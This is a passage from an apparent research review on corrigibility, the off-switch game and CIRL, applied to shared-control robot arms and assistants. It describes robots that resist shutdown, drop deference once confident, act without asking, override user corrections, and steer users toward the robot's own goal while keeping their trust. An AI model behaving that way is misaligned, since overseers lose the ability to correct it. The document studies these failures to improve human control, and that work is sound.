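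The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and learns from the person's orders. But its formula values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order can change its choice. In 5 percent of cases the fault coincides with θ = 1 and the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case yielded the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the robot evaluates it in the same way, because the robot values shutting down at 0. The theorems that favour deference assume that the robot's belief about θ is correct or will become correct, but here it stays wrong. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as a wrong formula.

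Hard-coding the shutdown response helps because the person can order the safe action and then, if the robot takes the risky path anyway, order it to shut down. This yields 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The protection disappears if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the person can't order a shutdown. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but a large reward makes sound robots shut down as well. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have received works if the robot does slightly worse by avoiding the button than by approaching it, and fails if it does slightly better.

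Carey also found a flaw in the test period. Suppose an arm cannot distinguish setting a cup down from dropping it, and records both as "release". It will predict all ten of the person's orders correctly and pass the test, but then drop the cup every time.

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, accept that this is a real problem but reply that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. They know of no claim that CIRL was meant to cover such cases. Carey's conclusion is less critical of CIRL than the paper's title suggests. Carey calls for a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system, together with a robot that has no incentive to remove it, and thinks it is feasible to describe such a robot within CIRL. For a robot arm, the override is ordinary engineering. The example shows that uncertainty can't replace the override, because the robot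 was uncertain about θ but the mistake lay elsewhere.

### A robot with nothing left to learn

A second objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call the problem of *fully updated deference*, applies even without a programming error. A robot that defers because the person knows something it doesn't can learn that thing by asking or watching, and then it has no reason to defer. A robot that foresees this may have a reason to resist shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

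Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the point with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its makers argue that it should let them switch it off, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them for the colour, they answer red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips. It was uncertain only about the colour, not about whether to make paperclips. Similarly, a robot arm that asks "mug or bottle?" when the person wants the spoon is uncertain only about which of two wrong options to choose.

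The usual reply is that it depends on whether the true objective is on the robot's list of possible objectives. If it is, and the robot updates correctly, then a robot that has learned everything is right to carry on, and the person loses nothing when it stops deferring. This is the limit that Milli and colleagues describe, in which the robot follows only the optimal orders. If the true objective is missing, the robot can become sure of something false, which is the same problem as Carey's. Freedman and Gleave give the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When the user asks for chocolate, the AI may conclude that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes.

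The reply seems sound as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on the list of objectives rather than on deference. In the forum discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, even a sceptic of the objection agrees that uncertainty about the objective matters only while there is still information to gain.

A robot can also run out of useful evidence before it becomes certain of a person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that if an action is optimal for two goals, and the robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, seeing that action cannot make the robot certain of either goal, however rational the person is. If no further evidence is coming, the robot's remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to ask.

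### Fallible people, repeated tasks and the cost of asking

Real people make mistakes, and this weakens deference well before the robot is certain. When the person in Wängberg and colleagues' model chooses wrongly, the two players are opponents, even though the robot is trying to maximize the person's payoff. With the symbols used earlier for their five numbers, the robot prefers waiting to acting when

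$$(1-p)\,r_-\,\ell > p\,(1-r_+)\,g$$

The left side is the harm that the person would prevent, and the right side is the good that they would block by mistake.

In the mug example, a correct grasp is worth 2 and a wrong one −3. If the person answers wrongly one time in ten, grasping without asking and waiting for permission have equal expected value when the robot is about 93 percent sure that the mug is the right object. With the joystick pushes described earlier ($K = 1$), the robot is 88 percent sure after two pushes and should wait for permission. After a third push it is 95 percent sure and should grasp without asking, even though the person is as reliable as before.

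Freedman and Gleave examine two more assumptions of the off-switch game, that it lasts one round and that giving feedback takes no time or effort. In a game of 100 rounds, if the person answers the robot's first proposal with "switch off", there are 99 rounds left in which another action might be worth taking, so the robot's best policy is to stay on, do nothing for the moment and propose something else. Adding a third answer, "wait", fixes this. A rational person can say "wait" when another proposal might be welcome, so the robot has no reason to resist if the person says "switch off" instead.

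People also find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so their errors grow with the length of the plan. A robot can ask about one small step at a time, but then it has to ask many more questions. Freedman and Gleave imagine an assistant that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. A robot designed to avoid interrupting people too often will skip some of these questions and act while still slightly unsure.

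The researchers are not very worried about this outcome. Under the strict definition, a corrigible robot gives the person the chance to switch it off and complies. Their robots that fail this definition mostly pause or ask for more information, and rarely carry out the action the person has just rejected. For an arm that serves someone lunch, moving on to the next object after a refusal is arguably what the person wants.

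Some of a person's apparent mistakes come from the way the robot asks its question. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently each time. By the inequality above, a robot that considers them an unreliable judge has less reason to wait for them. The remedy is to let people answer that they cannot choose.

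### When the robot knows something the person does not

All the cases so far assume that the person can judge the robot's action at least as well as the robot can, apart from occasional errors. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption but modeled the person as perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

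| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so they agree. The pair earns 1 on average.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then earns 3 or −1. For modern code, the person refuses on version 1.0, earning 0, and agrees on version 2.0, earning 5. The average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does better. The best assistant therefore acts without asking half of the time, even though the person is perfectly rational. This policy also helps the person, who can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

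If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could make every decision and the pair would average a payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. Partial improvements in information or communication can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, letting the person see the full version number instead of only the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the best assistant then waits less often. In another of their games, the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one extra message.

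Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what the person cares about, so a policy that avoids shutdown to maximize the payoff can be a concern even if maximizing it is the assistant's job. They leave open how often games like theirs arise in practice. A person and a robot arm looking at the same table have most of the same relevant information, but an arm with a force sensor may detect that a mug is slipping before the person can see it.

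### How much there was to keep

In these results, a robot with a short list of possible goals has a real but temporary incentive to accept correction. The incentive lasts while the robot is unsure, the true objective is on its list, and the person's answer is easy enough to get and reliable enough to improve on the robot's own choice. *The Veto Variable* describes a similar limit, where preserving human correction loses its value for an agent that treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference.

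A robot crosses that boundary as it infers the person's goal, and in shared control it is supposed to do so quickly. For the joystick arm with $K = 1$ and a person who errs one time in ten, the robot's incentive to wait lasted for two pushes. Roboticists who adopted goal inference without the argument for deference therefore gave up a modest benefit in the cases their models covered.

The person who wants the spoon falls outside those cases. Keeping a full belief over the mug and the bottle does not help them once the robot is sure of the mug. Some recent work ranks the shutdown instruction above the task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon propose giving it lexical priority, so no amount of value from the task can outweigh it. The robot then stops because of this ranking, however certain it is about the goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to specified circumstances,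 on the grounds that different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. A robot arm might stop at once above an empty table, but put down a pan of boiling water before stopping.

The test period proposed by Milli and colleagues is simpler to implement than maintaining a full belief about the person's goals or solving the assistance game. The robot checks whether any objective it knows can explain the person's instructions, and simply obeys if none can. A shared-control arm could use a version of this check with little added complexity, though it would still miss the spoon behind the mug.

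## Shared-control robots that infer the user's goal

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), published a year before CIRL, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell programmed a robot arm to plan using its full probability distribution over the user's possible goals. Most shared-control robots of the time, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, picked the most likely goal and then helped with that one. Because the arm takes its uncertainty into account when planning, it meets the first condition of the off-switch theorem, which makes it a useful baseline for the work that followed CIRL.

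### Helping before the goal is clear

Keeping the whole belief was meant to let the robot help before it was confident of the user's goal. On a cluttered table, a robot may not know which object the user wants until the hand has almost reached it, so waiting for confidence means giving little help before then. But some movements help with several goals at once. If the mug and the bottle are both at the far side of the table, moving forward is right for either.

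Javdani and colleagues model this as a POMDP in which only the goal $g$ is hidden. The user gives an input $u$ with the joystick, and the robot sees it and adds an action $a$. The robot updates its belief about the goal by assuming that the user is noisily rational, and it counts only the user's inputs as evidence, not the path the hand took. Otherwise, when the robot's help moved the hand toward the mug, the robot would treat that movement as evidence that the user wanted the mug, and its own actions would make it certain.

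Solving this POMDP exactly is intractable when the arm moves continuously, so they used a shortcut called *hindsight optimization*. For each goal, the robot works out the cost of finishing the task if it knew that goal, then averages the costs using its belief:

$$Q(b,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

Here $x$ is the arm's position, $b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally for goal $g$ afterwards. The robot moves in the direction that lowers the average cost fastest. Because each $Q_g$ is calculated for a robot that knows the goal, using this average amounts to assuming that the robot will learn the goal at the next step.

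When the arm is halfway between the mug and the bottle and the robot assigns each a 50 percent probability of being the user's goal, its pulls toward the two cancel and it adds nothing. If the probability of the mug rises to 73 percent, the robot pulls toward the mug at 46 percent of its full strength, the difference between the two probabilities. The robot adds this pull to the user's full command. If user and robot can each move the arm at 10 centimetres a second, a user pushing toward the bottle still moves it that way at 5.4 centimetres a second. If the robot were certain that the goal was the mug, it would cancel the user's push and the arm would not move.

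Ten people with experience in robotics tried the arm, using two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They finished faster and moved the joysticks less than they did with a blending robot based on Dragan and Srinivasa's. They also felt less in control and tended to prefer the blending robot, though not by a statistically significant margin. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". People who preferred blending often pushed against the new robot's help, even when they finished sooner with it.

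*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) then tested a harder task. In it, 23 able-bodied people used a commercial assistive arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controls two of the arm's six directions at a time, so users have to keep switching modes. The blending robot's confidence in the user's goal was high enough for it to help only 31 percent of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to start helping. The belief-averaging robot turned the fork downward and moved toward all three bites from the start, since that was useful whichever bite the user wanted. People using it finished the whole alignment in 18.5 seconds on average. They succeeded more often with it than with blending or an unaided joystick, and this time they ranked it above blending.

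Participants' sense of control fell with each increase in autonomy, from the plain joystick through blending and belief-averaging to a fully autonomous robot. They did not consistently prefer either the faster methods or those that gave them more control. The autonomous robot was the fastest of the four, but it chose the bite itself, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

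A third experiment gives some evidence that a robot responds better when people change course if it keeps updating its belief about their goal. Participants tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the boxes. One version of the robot chose a box as soon as it was 50 percent confident about which box the person would take next, then stopped monitoring the person until it had finished. It spent 0.44 percent of the time within 8 centimetres of the person's hand. The version that kept updating its belief never came that close, but the task took 65.9 seconds, compared with 60.6 seconds for the first version.

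### Where the value of correction drops out

In the feeding study, the robot sometimes worked against the user's corrections. Its camera sometimes placed a bite slightly wrong, and people tried to adjust the fork's position. The method reduces its help as the fork nears a target, to leave room for such adjustments, but Javdani and colleagues report that it "will continually move the robot's end effector back to the erroneous location". The robot had the right bite but the wrong coordinates for it, and none of the goals on its list lay where the user was pushing, so it could not learn of the error from the user's input. The researchers suggest detecting such cases and reducing the help.

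That failure comes from the list of goals. The planning shortcut creates a different gap, which the grasp from the off-switch example illustrates. The grasp was worth +2 to the person with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.5, while waiting for a rational person was worth 1.4. If someone has unplugged the joystick, the robot learns nothing by waiting, and the best it can do afterwards is still worth 0.5. Keeping the person able to intervene is therefore worth 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9.

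A planner using hindsight optimization gets a different answer because it assumes that the robot will know the goal at the next step, whatever happens. There is a 0.7 probability that the goal is the mug, in which case the robot collects 2, and a 0.3 probability that it is the bottle, in which case the robot holds off and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 1.4 with or without a working joystick.

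| | Actual value of waiting | Value under hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick connected | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Joystick unplugged | 0.5 | 1.4 |

While the user's goal is uncertain, this planner ranks waiting above grasping, so the robot looks deferential. But the planner assigns no value to the person's ability to correct it, and it would choose to unplug the joystick if doing so improved its objective even slightly.

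The arm in these experiments cannot unplug its joystick, but a more realistic problem is that it could move too fast for the person to correct it. Suppose a fast approach to the mug saves 0.1 but ends before the person can react. The planner values the fast approach at 1.4 and the slow one at 1.3, so it chooses the fast one. The fast approach is actually worth 0.5, because the planner wrongly assumes it will learn the person's goal on the way.

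The calculation also leaves out the person's future input. To compute each $Q_g$ quickly, Javdani and colleagues assumed that the user would stop giving input and the robot would finish alone. They argue that people steer continuously, so the robot gets information without having to seek it, which is reasonable for a joystick. They also wanted to avoid annoying the user. A robot that valued information might move its hand to wherever the user's next input would be most revealing, and earlier research suggested that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as an oracle. An exact solution of the POMDP would account for what the robot could learn from later inputs, but it might also make the robot behave this way.

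Here an approximation removed the robot's incentive to stay correctable as a side effect, and nobody had argued against that incentive. The 2015 paper predates the deference rationale, and the 2017 paper, which could have discussed it, cites neither CIRL nor the off-switch paper.

### A CIRL game in which the robot is the teacher

Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*, set up shared control as a CIRL game. They use the game for its account of communication, and they cite the CIRL paper but not the off-switch paper.

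In Jonnavittula and Losey's example, a user wants a notepad that lies next to a marker. Pushing the joystick straight at the notepad is ambiguous, because the marker lies in almost the same direction. Pushing up could mean the notepad and pushing down the marker, or the reverse. Either code works if both sides know it, so the CIRL game has several equally good solutions. Jonnavittula and Losey call the chosen code a *convention*. The user knows the task but not the convention. The robot knows only the convention, so it teaches the user how to signal the task, whereas in the original apprenticeship game the human taught the robot.

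The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, with the convention $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$, the chance of each input given the task, as its model of the user. It then takes the single likeliest task, θ\*, and chooses its own movement by

$$a_R = \arg\max_a \frac{\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta^*)}{\sum_\theta \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\theta^*}(s) - Q_{\theta^*}(s,a) \le \epsilon$$

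The fraction measures how clearly a movement would signal θ\* if the user had made it. The constraint limits the detour. $V$ is the most reward the robot could collect on task θ\*, $Q$ is what it would collect after making this movement, and ε is the largest loss the designer allows. Suppose a user who wants the notepad pushes straight ahead 50 percent of the time and up 40 percent, while a user who wants the marker pushes straight ahead 45 percent of the time and up 5 percent. Straight ahead scores 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and up scores 0.4/0.45, or 0.89. The robot therefore steers the arm upward on its way to the notepad, provided the loss is at most ε, and the user is meant to copy the movement next time. The arm then follows a blend of the user's command and the robot's.

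When choosing a movement, the robot uses its belief only to pick out θ\*, so it moves the same way whether it is 51 or 99 percent sure of the notepad. In the terms of the off-switch theorem, it is using a point estimate, even though it has computed a full belief. $V$ and $Q$ are also based on the assumption that the robot will finish the task without the person's help, as in Javdani and colleagues' shortcut.

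Jonnavittula and Losey bound the number of wrong joystick inputs a user makes while learning the convention. If the robot only waits, that number grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. If the robot demonstrates the convention, the number stays below a constant, provided that the user has some chance of trying every input and copies what the robot shows. A user whom the robot misreads has to "continually intervene and correct the robot's motion", and the analysis treats this as effort to eliminate, which is sensible for a tired user. But the off-switch argument depends entirely on the value of such interventions, and this version of the assistance game treats them only as a burden.

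Twenty-seven people tested the method on an industrial arm, nine in each of three groups. One group used ordinary shared control, the second used it with written descriptions of the convention, and the third used the teaching robot. Success meant completing the intended task with fewer joystick inputs than the average participant. The teaching robot's group did better than the ordinary group at all three arrangements of a soup can and a notepad, and better than the written-instructions group at two. The teaching robot's group also did best with a deliberately odd convention, in which small left-and-right wiggles meant a drawer and large ones meant the soup can. What people learned hardly transferred when they steered in a new arrangement without assistance. In every group, their inputs were only 2 to 4 percent clearer to the robot than before.

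Eight of the nine people with the teaching robot adapted within an interaction or two. The ninth never did, and pushed the opposite way to cancel the robot's guidance and go straight to the object. The equations don't account well for this behavior. If up means the notepad, then pushing down to cancel an upward swing counts as evidence for the marker. The user cannot tell the robot that it has the right object but should stop swinging the arm. Jonnavittula and Losey propose adding written instructions so that such users understand why the robot is altering their motion. This might well reduce the conflict, but it would change only the user's response and not the robot's.

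### Giving way to keep the user's trust

Javdani and colleagues' robot treats the user's goal as correct by definition. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, by Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, dropped that assumption in March 2017, because a user may steer toward a grasp that will slip or stack something heavy on something fragile. Their robot knows from the start which goal is best. It is uncertain about which goal the user is pursuing and about the user's *adaptability*, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal once they see the robot heading for it.

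In this set-up the joystick only sends a signal, and the robot alone moves the arm. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that a robot built to maximize task performance would then ignore the user completely, so they added a penalty for disagreeing with the user. The robot gets a reward of 11 for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for reaching the other, and loses 0.32 for each step it spends visibly heading for a different bottle from the user's.

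Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, three steps of disagreement with a user who will never switch reduce the robot's reward by 0.96, slightly less than the extra point for the better bottle, while four steps reduce it by 1.28. The robot therefore gives way to a stubborn user when the disagreement would be long, and continues when it has nearly reached its own goal. Something like this happened in the simulations. Some stubborn simulated users began by pushing straight ahead, and by the time the robot recognized their stubbornness, it was so close to its own goal that it finished there anyway.

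This robot yields because its designers penalize it for disagreeing with the user. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty it would always go to its preferred bottle. When a user insists on the left bottle, the robot changes its estimate of what they want and how stubborn they are, but it still rates the right bottle as better. This differs from the deference rationale in the off-switch game, where a person's objection is evidence that the action is bad. Nikolaidis and colleagues cite no work on assistance games.

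The researchers tested the robot on 51 people. Each person chose which of two bottles the arm should pick up first, and the researchers then designated the other bottle as the better one. Of the 16 people who used the adaptive robot, nine were guiding it to the robot's preferred bottle by the third and final trial. Only two of the 17 people whose robot helped with their own goal ever switched. Average trust in the adaptive robot was 3.94 out of 5, which was higher than for a robot that always ignored the user and not significantly different from trust in the robot that helped with the user's own goal.

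A robot can apparently get people to abandon their first choice without losing their trust. Whether this is good for them depends on whether the robot is right, which was assumed in this experiment. If the robot had been wrong about the bottles, the same behaviour would have led nine people away from a correct choice, and the trust ratings would not have revealed the mistake.

### Protecting the user's options instead of guessing the goal

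Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, begin from assistance games, citing CIRL though not the off-switch paper, and then abandon goal inference. Their reason is that it fails when people act in ways the model doesn't allow for, or want something that isn't on the list. Their assistant tries instead to increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much the person can affect what happens next:

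$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

$A$ is a sequence of the person's next $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state they lead to, and $I$ is the mutual information between the two. When actions have predictable results, $\mathcal{E}$ is the logarithm of the number of different states the person could bring about. An arm that leaves a mug, a bottle and a spoon within reach gives its user $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, while an arm that leaves only the mug within reach gives 0. The spoon counts even if nobody listed it as a goal. The assistant's total reward is its general reward, such as for avoiding collisions, plus $c_{emp}\,\mathcal{E}$, where the designer chooses the weight $c_{emp}$.

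Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. These are the results when the person started at the centre, surrounded by four blocks:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
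| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the cause was a block that the assistant had put on top of the true goal. The person then stood beside the block with no useful move to make. Standing still gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there until time ran out. The assistant had removed the person's only means of correcting it, and its planning did not count that as a loss. The unplugged joystick is a more contrived example of the same problem. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that point would have solved the problem, since moving the block away gives the person more places to go.

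They also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that could not see the flags adjusted the controls. Empowerment takes too long to compute in real time, so the copilot used the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations as a rough substitute. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this copilot, and 17 percent with one trained without the bonus. They also rated it higher for leaving them in control, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

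An assistant that preserves a person's options may still not obey them. When Du and colleagues set $c_{emp}$ too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, preventing the landing. Their assistant also has a built-in value for human control, whereas under the deference rationale that value would come from uncertainty. Because the value is built in, it doesn't fade as the robot becomes confident, but it also makes the assistant slow to help when the goal is obvious.

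### Changing goals and visible guesses

Large language models have since made the fixed list of goals less necessary. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the list as a *particle filter*, a set of weighted guesses that the robot can replace as things change. A language model receives a description of the scene and proposes goals, such as opening the oven, until no more than 5 percent of its proposals have come up only once (two out of 40, for example), which suggests that few likely goals are missing. The user's joystick movements then raise or lower the weight of each goal. Once the oven is open, putting food in it can join the list. The spoon could also join if the robot's cameras can see it.

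The robot helps only with the most likely goal, and only when that goal's weight passes 0.8. Its share of the blended command is then 10 percent, which Fu and colleagues chose so that the user can always override it. If the robot is pulling toward the mug and the user pushes toward the bottle, both at 10 centimetres a second, the arm moves toward the bottle at 8. They also cap every weight at 0.95 to prevent overconfidence. If a robot calculated the value of asking, a cap like that would always leave it a small incentive to ask, worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 in the mug example. Fu and colleagues' robot yields because of its settings, not because it makes this calculation. One of those settings withdraws the robot's help when the user's input fits none of the proposed goals.

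The robot also learns from corrections in a way the earlier ones could not. It records how the user finished a task, and the language model uses the recording to write or revise the code for helping with that task. In a study with 12 participants, on tasks where the robot started with no skills, participants had to do everything themselves the first time, and by the third attempt all of them succeeded. Participants were about as fast and successful with this robot as with a plain joystick but spent less time steering, and 11 of them preferred it to the alternatives. They complained that one rival system "often resisted their inputs" and that another "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

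A robot's wrong guess about the user's goal is hard to correct if the user can't see it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, give the example of a tissue and a cup that lie in the same direction, so the shortest paths to them look alike. Their robot chooses the movement that maximizes $\lambda\mathcal{L} + Q$ for the likeliest goal. $Q$ rewards getting close to that goal. $\mathcal{L}$ is the logarithm of how many times likelier the movement would be from a user who wanted that goal than from one who wanted the most easily confused alternative. A larger λ gives more weight to distinguishing the two goals, so the robot exaggerates its movement more.

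In a simulation with 20 people and two targets, the researchers paused each run halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. People were right 54 percent of the time with ordinary motion, hardly better than guessing, and 96 percent of the time when the robot moderately exaggerated its motion. On a real robot arm, 15 people used 27 percent less joystick effort with the exaggerated motion, though the task took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

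If a robot weighed whether to defer, deferring would be worth more when the user was better informed. Suppose the person in the mug example never blocks a good grasp but catches only half of the bad ones because they can't tell what the arm is doing. Waiting for them is worth 1.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.95. If they catch 96 percent, it is worth 1.36. Making the robot's guesses visible therefore strengthens the case for leaving the decision to the person.

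Liu and colleagues use the robot's estimates of the user's goal mainly to let the person hand over control sooner. The user's share of control starts at 60 percent and falls to as little as 20 percent as the robot gains confidence and nears its goal. When the robot is close to the mug and 95 percent confident that the user wants it, the user's share is 25 percent. If the user then pushes toward the bottle at 10 centimetres a second, and the robot pushes equally fast in the opposite direction, the arm keeps moving toward the mug at 5 centimetres a second until the user's pushing lowers the robot's confidence. Letting go of the stick gives the robot full control. Operators stop many machines by releasing the control, so a startled user who lets go to stop the arm could easily give the robot full control instead.

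The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they acknowledge that their method could make a mistaken belief "harder for the user to ignore". They cite no work on assistance games.

### Six robots and what researchers measured

The five questions drawn from the off-switch theorem give these answers:

| Robot | Plans with the whole belief? | Treats correction as evidence about the objective? | Could outweigh a correction? | Values keeping the person able to correct it? | Copes when its model is wrong? |
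|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javdani and colleagues | Yes | Yes, among listed goals | Yes, once confident | No | No: it pushed the fork back to the wrong place |
| Jonnavittula and Losey | No, likeliest task only | Yes, read through its own convention | Yes, if the blend favours it | No | No provision for it |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | Yes about the user, but it takes the best goal as known | About what the user wants, not about which goal is better | Yes, it alone moves the arm | No, it pays a penalty for disagreeing | Not if it is wrong about the best goal |
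| Du and colleagues | No belief about goals | Not explicitly | Yes, in the lander game | Indirectly, by valuing the person's options | Yes for unlisted goals, but it may hover |
| Fu and colleagues | No, likeliest goal only | Yes, and about how to do the task | No, its share is 10 percent | No | Often: it can propose new goals or withdraw |
| Liu and colleagues | No, likeliest goal only | Yes | Yes, with a share of up to 80 percent | No | Untested when confident and wrong |

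Two of these six papers cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and they depart in different ways from the argument that uncertainty about the person's goal makes a robot defer. Jonnavittula and Losey keep the assistance game, but their robot acts on a point estimate of the goal. Du and colleagues protect the person's ability to act but no longer represent uncertainty about the objective. Fu and colleagues' robot is probably the easiest of the six to overrule, because of one number in the rule that blends the person's commands with the robot's.

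The field's usual measures give researchers little reason to build anything else. In their review of 195 papers, Hagenow and colleagues group the benefits to the human into less input, less time, better input and more output. The most common measure is a standard questionnaire about workload, and others include effort, tracking error, success rate and completion time. A correction worsens the score on most of these measures, even if it prevented something worse. A robot that kept its user able to intervene would score better only if the study included situations in which the robot was wrong.

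The studies are also small. Forty-one of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among the rest was ten. Studies this small can show that people finish faster, but they will rarely include one of the robot's occasional confident mistakes, when being able to correct it matters most. The review covers two journals and one general robotics conference, but not the main conference on human–robot interaction, where studies of user control are more likely to appear.

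## Collaborative robots that treat the person as a teacher

A person who cooks or builds alongside a robot usually has no joystick, so the robot has to infer what they want from how they do their share of the job. The person can choose actions partly to show the robot what they want. In the CIRL paper's paperclip example, a person gave up a little reward to do this. Later researchers solved the CIRL game for people and robots who reason about each other at every step, and those who presented a solution in 2026 claimed that it makes robots corrigible.

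Cognitive scientists call a person *pedagogic* when they choose actions to be informative, and a learner *pragmatic* when it interprets those actions as deliberate signals. A pragmatic, or *teaching-aware*, robot expects the person to teach, while a *literal* robot assumes the person acts as if alone, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does.

### Soup, salad and the meaning of a pause

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved CIRL for a noisily rational person who takes the robot's belief into account. The person chooses action $a^H$ with probability

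$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(K\,Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

where $b$ is the robot's belief, $Q$ is the total reward the pair can expect from then on, and a larger $K$ again means fewer mistakes. The robot uses the same formula to update $b$ by Bayes' rule. This is circular, because $Q$ depends on what the robot will do later, which depends on what it learns from $a^H$, which depends on $Q$. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and look, at each step, for values and an interpretation that agree with each other.

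The person in this model knows what the robot believes or can infer it from the robot's behavior. This is a demanding assumption when the robot has no face. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* that a robot teammate has to be an expressive speaker as well as a receptive listener, which would make the assumption more realistic.

Fisac and colleagues simulate a kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Salad needs spinach, and soup must not have any. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A literal robot learns too little from this, and the meal fails. A teaching-aware robot observes the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make that clear, so it switches to soup.

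With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one the person wants, the pair cooked the right meal this often:

| Simulated person | Person acts as if alone, literal robot | Person teaches, teaching-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| $K = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $K = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $K = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The comparison changes the person and the robot together, so it can't show which of them accounts for the improvement.

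In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made the CIRL game much faster to solve. The original conversion of CIRL into a POMDP treats every possible rule linking the person's goals to their moves as a separate option. If the person could have any of six recipes in mind and has three possible moves, there are $3^6 = 729$ such rules, and combining them with the robot's three moves gives 2,187 options at every step. But the person knows the goal, and the planner has already computed how the robot would respond to each move, so it can calculate what the person would do for each recipe and discard the other rules, leaving only the robot's three moves. With three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the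 six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds.

The method also works for people who make mistakes, provided that their choices depend on the value of each action. Malik and colleagues used this to pair different simulated people with different robots. These are the success rates for four recipes when the robot's model of the person, teaching or not, assumed no mistakes:

| What the person does | Teaching-aware robot | Literal robot |
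|---|---|---|
| Teaches, without mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, with mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Acts as if alone, without mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Acts as if alone, with mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the person's teaching, and whether the robot expected to be taught made little difference. The exception was a literal robot whose model allowed for mistakes, which reached only 75 percent when the person taught.

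Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 people and a virtual robot. Each human-robot pair had two turns to make a recipe. The teaching-aware robot did clearly better with five recipes to choose from, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers had told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other only an "observer", which may have affected the ratings. Even so, many participants described behaving the same way with both. One was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

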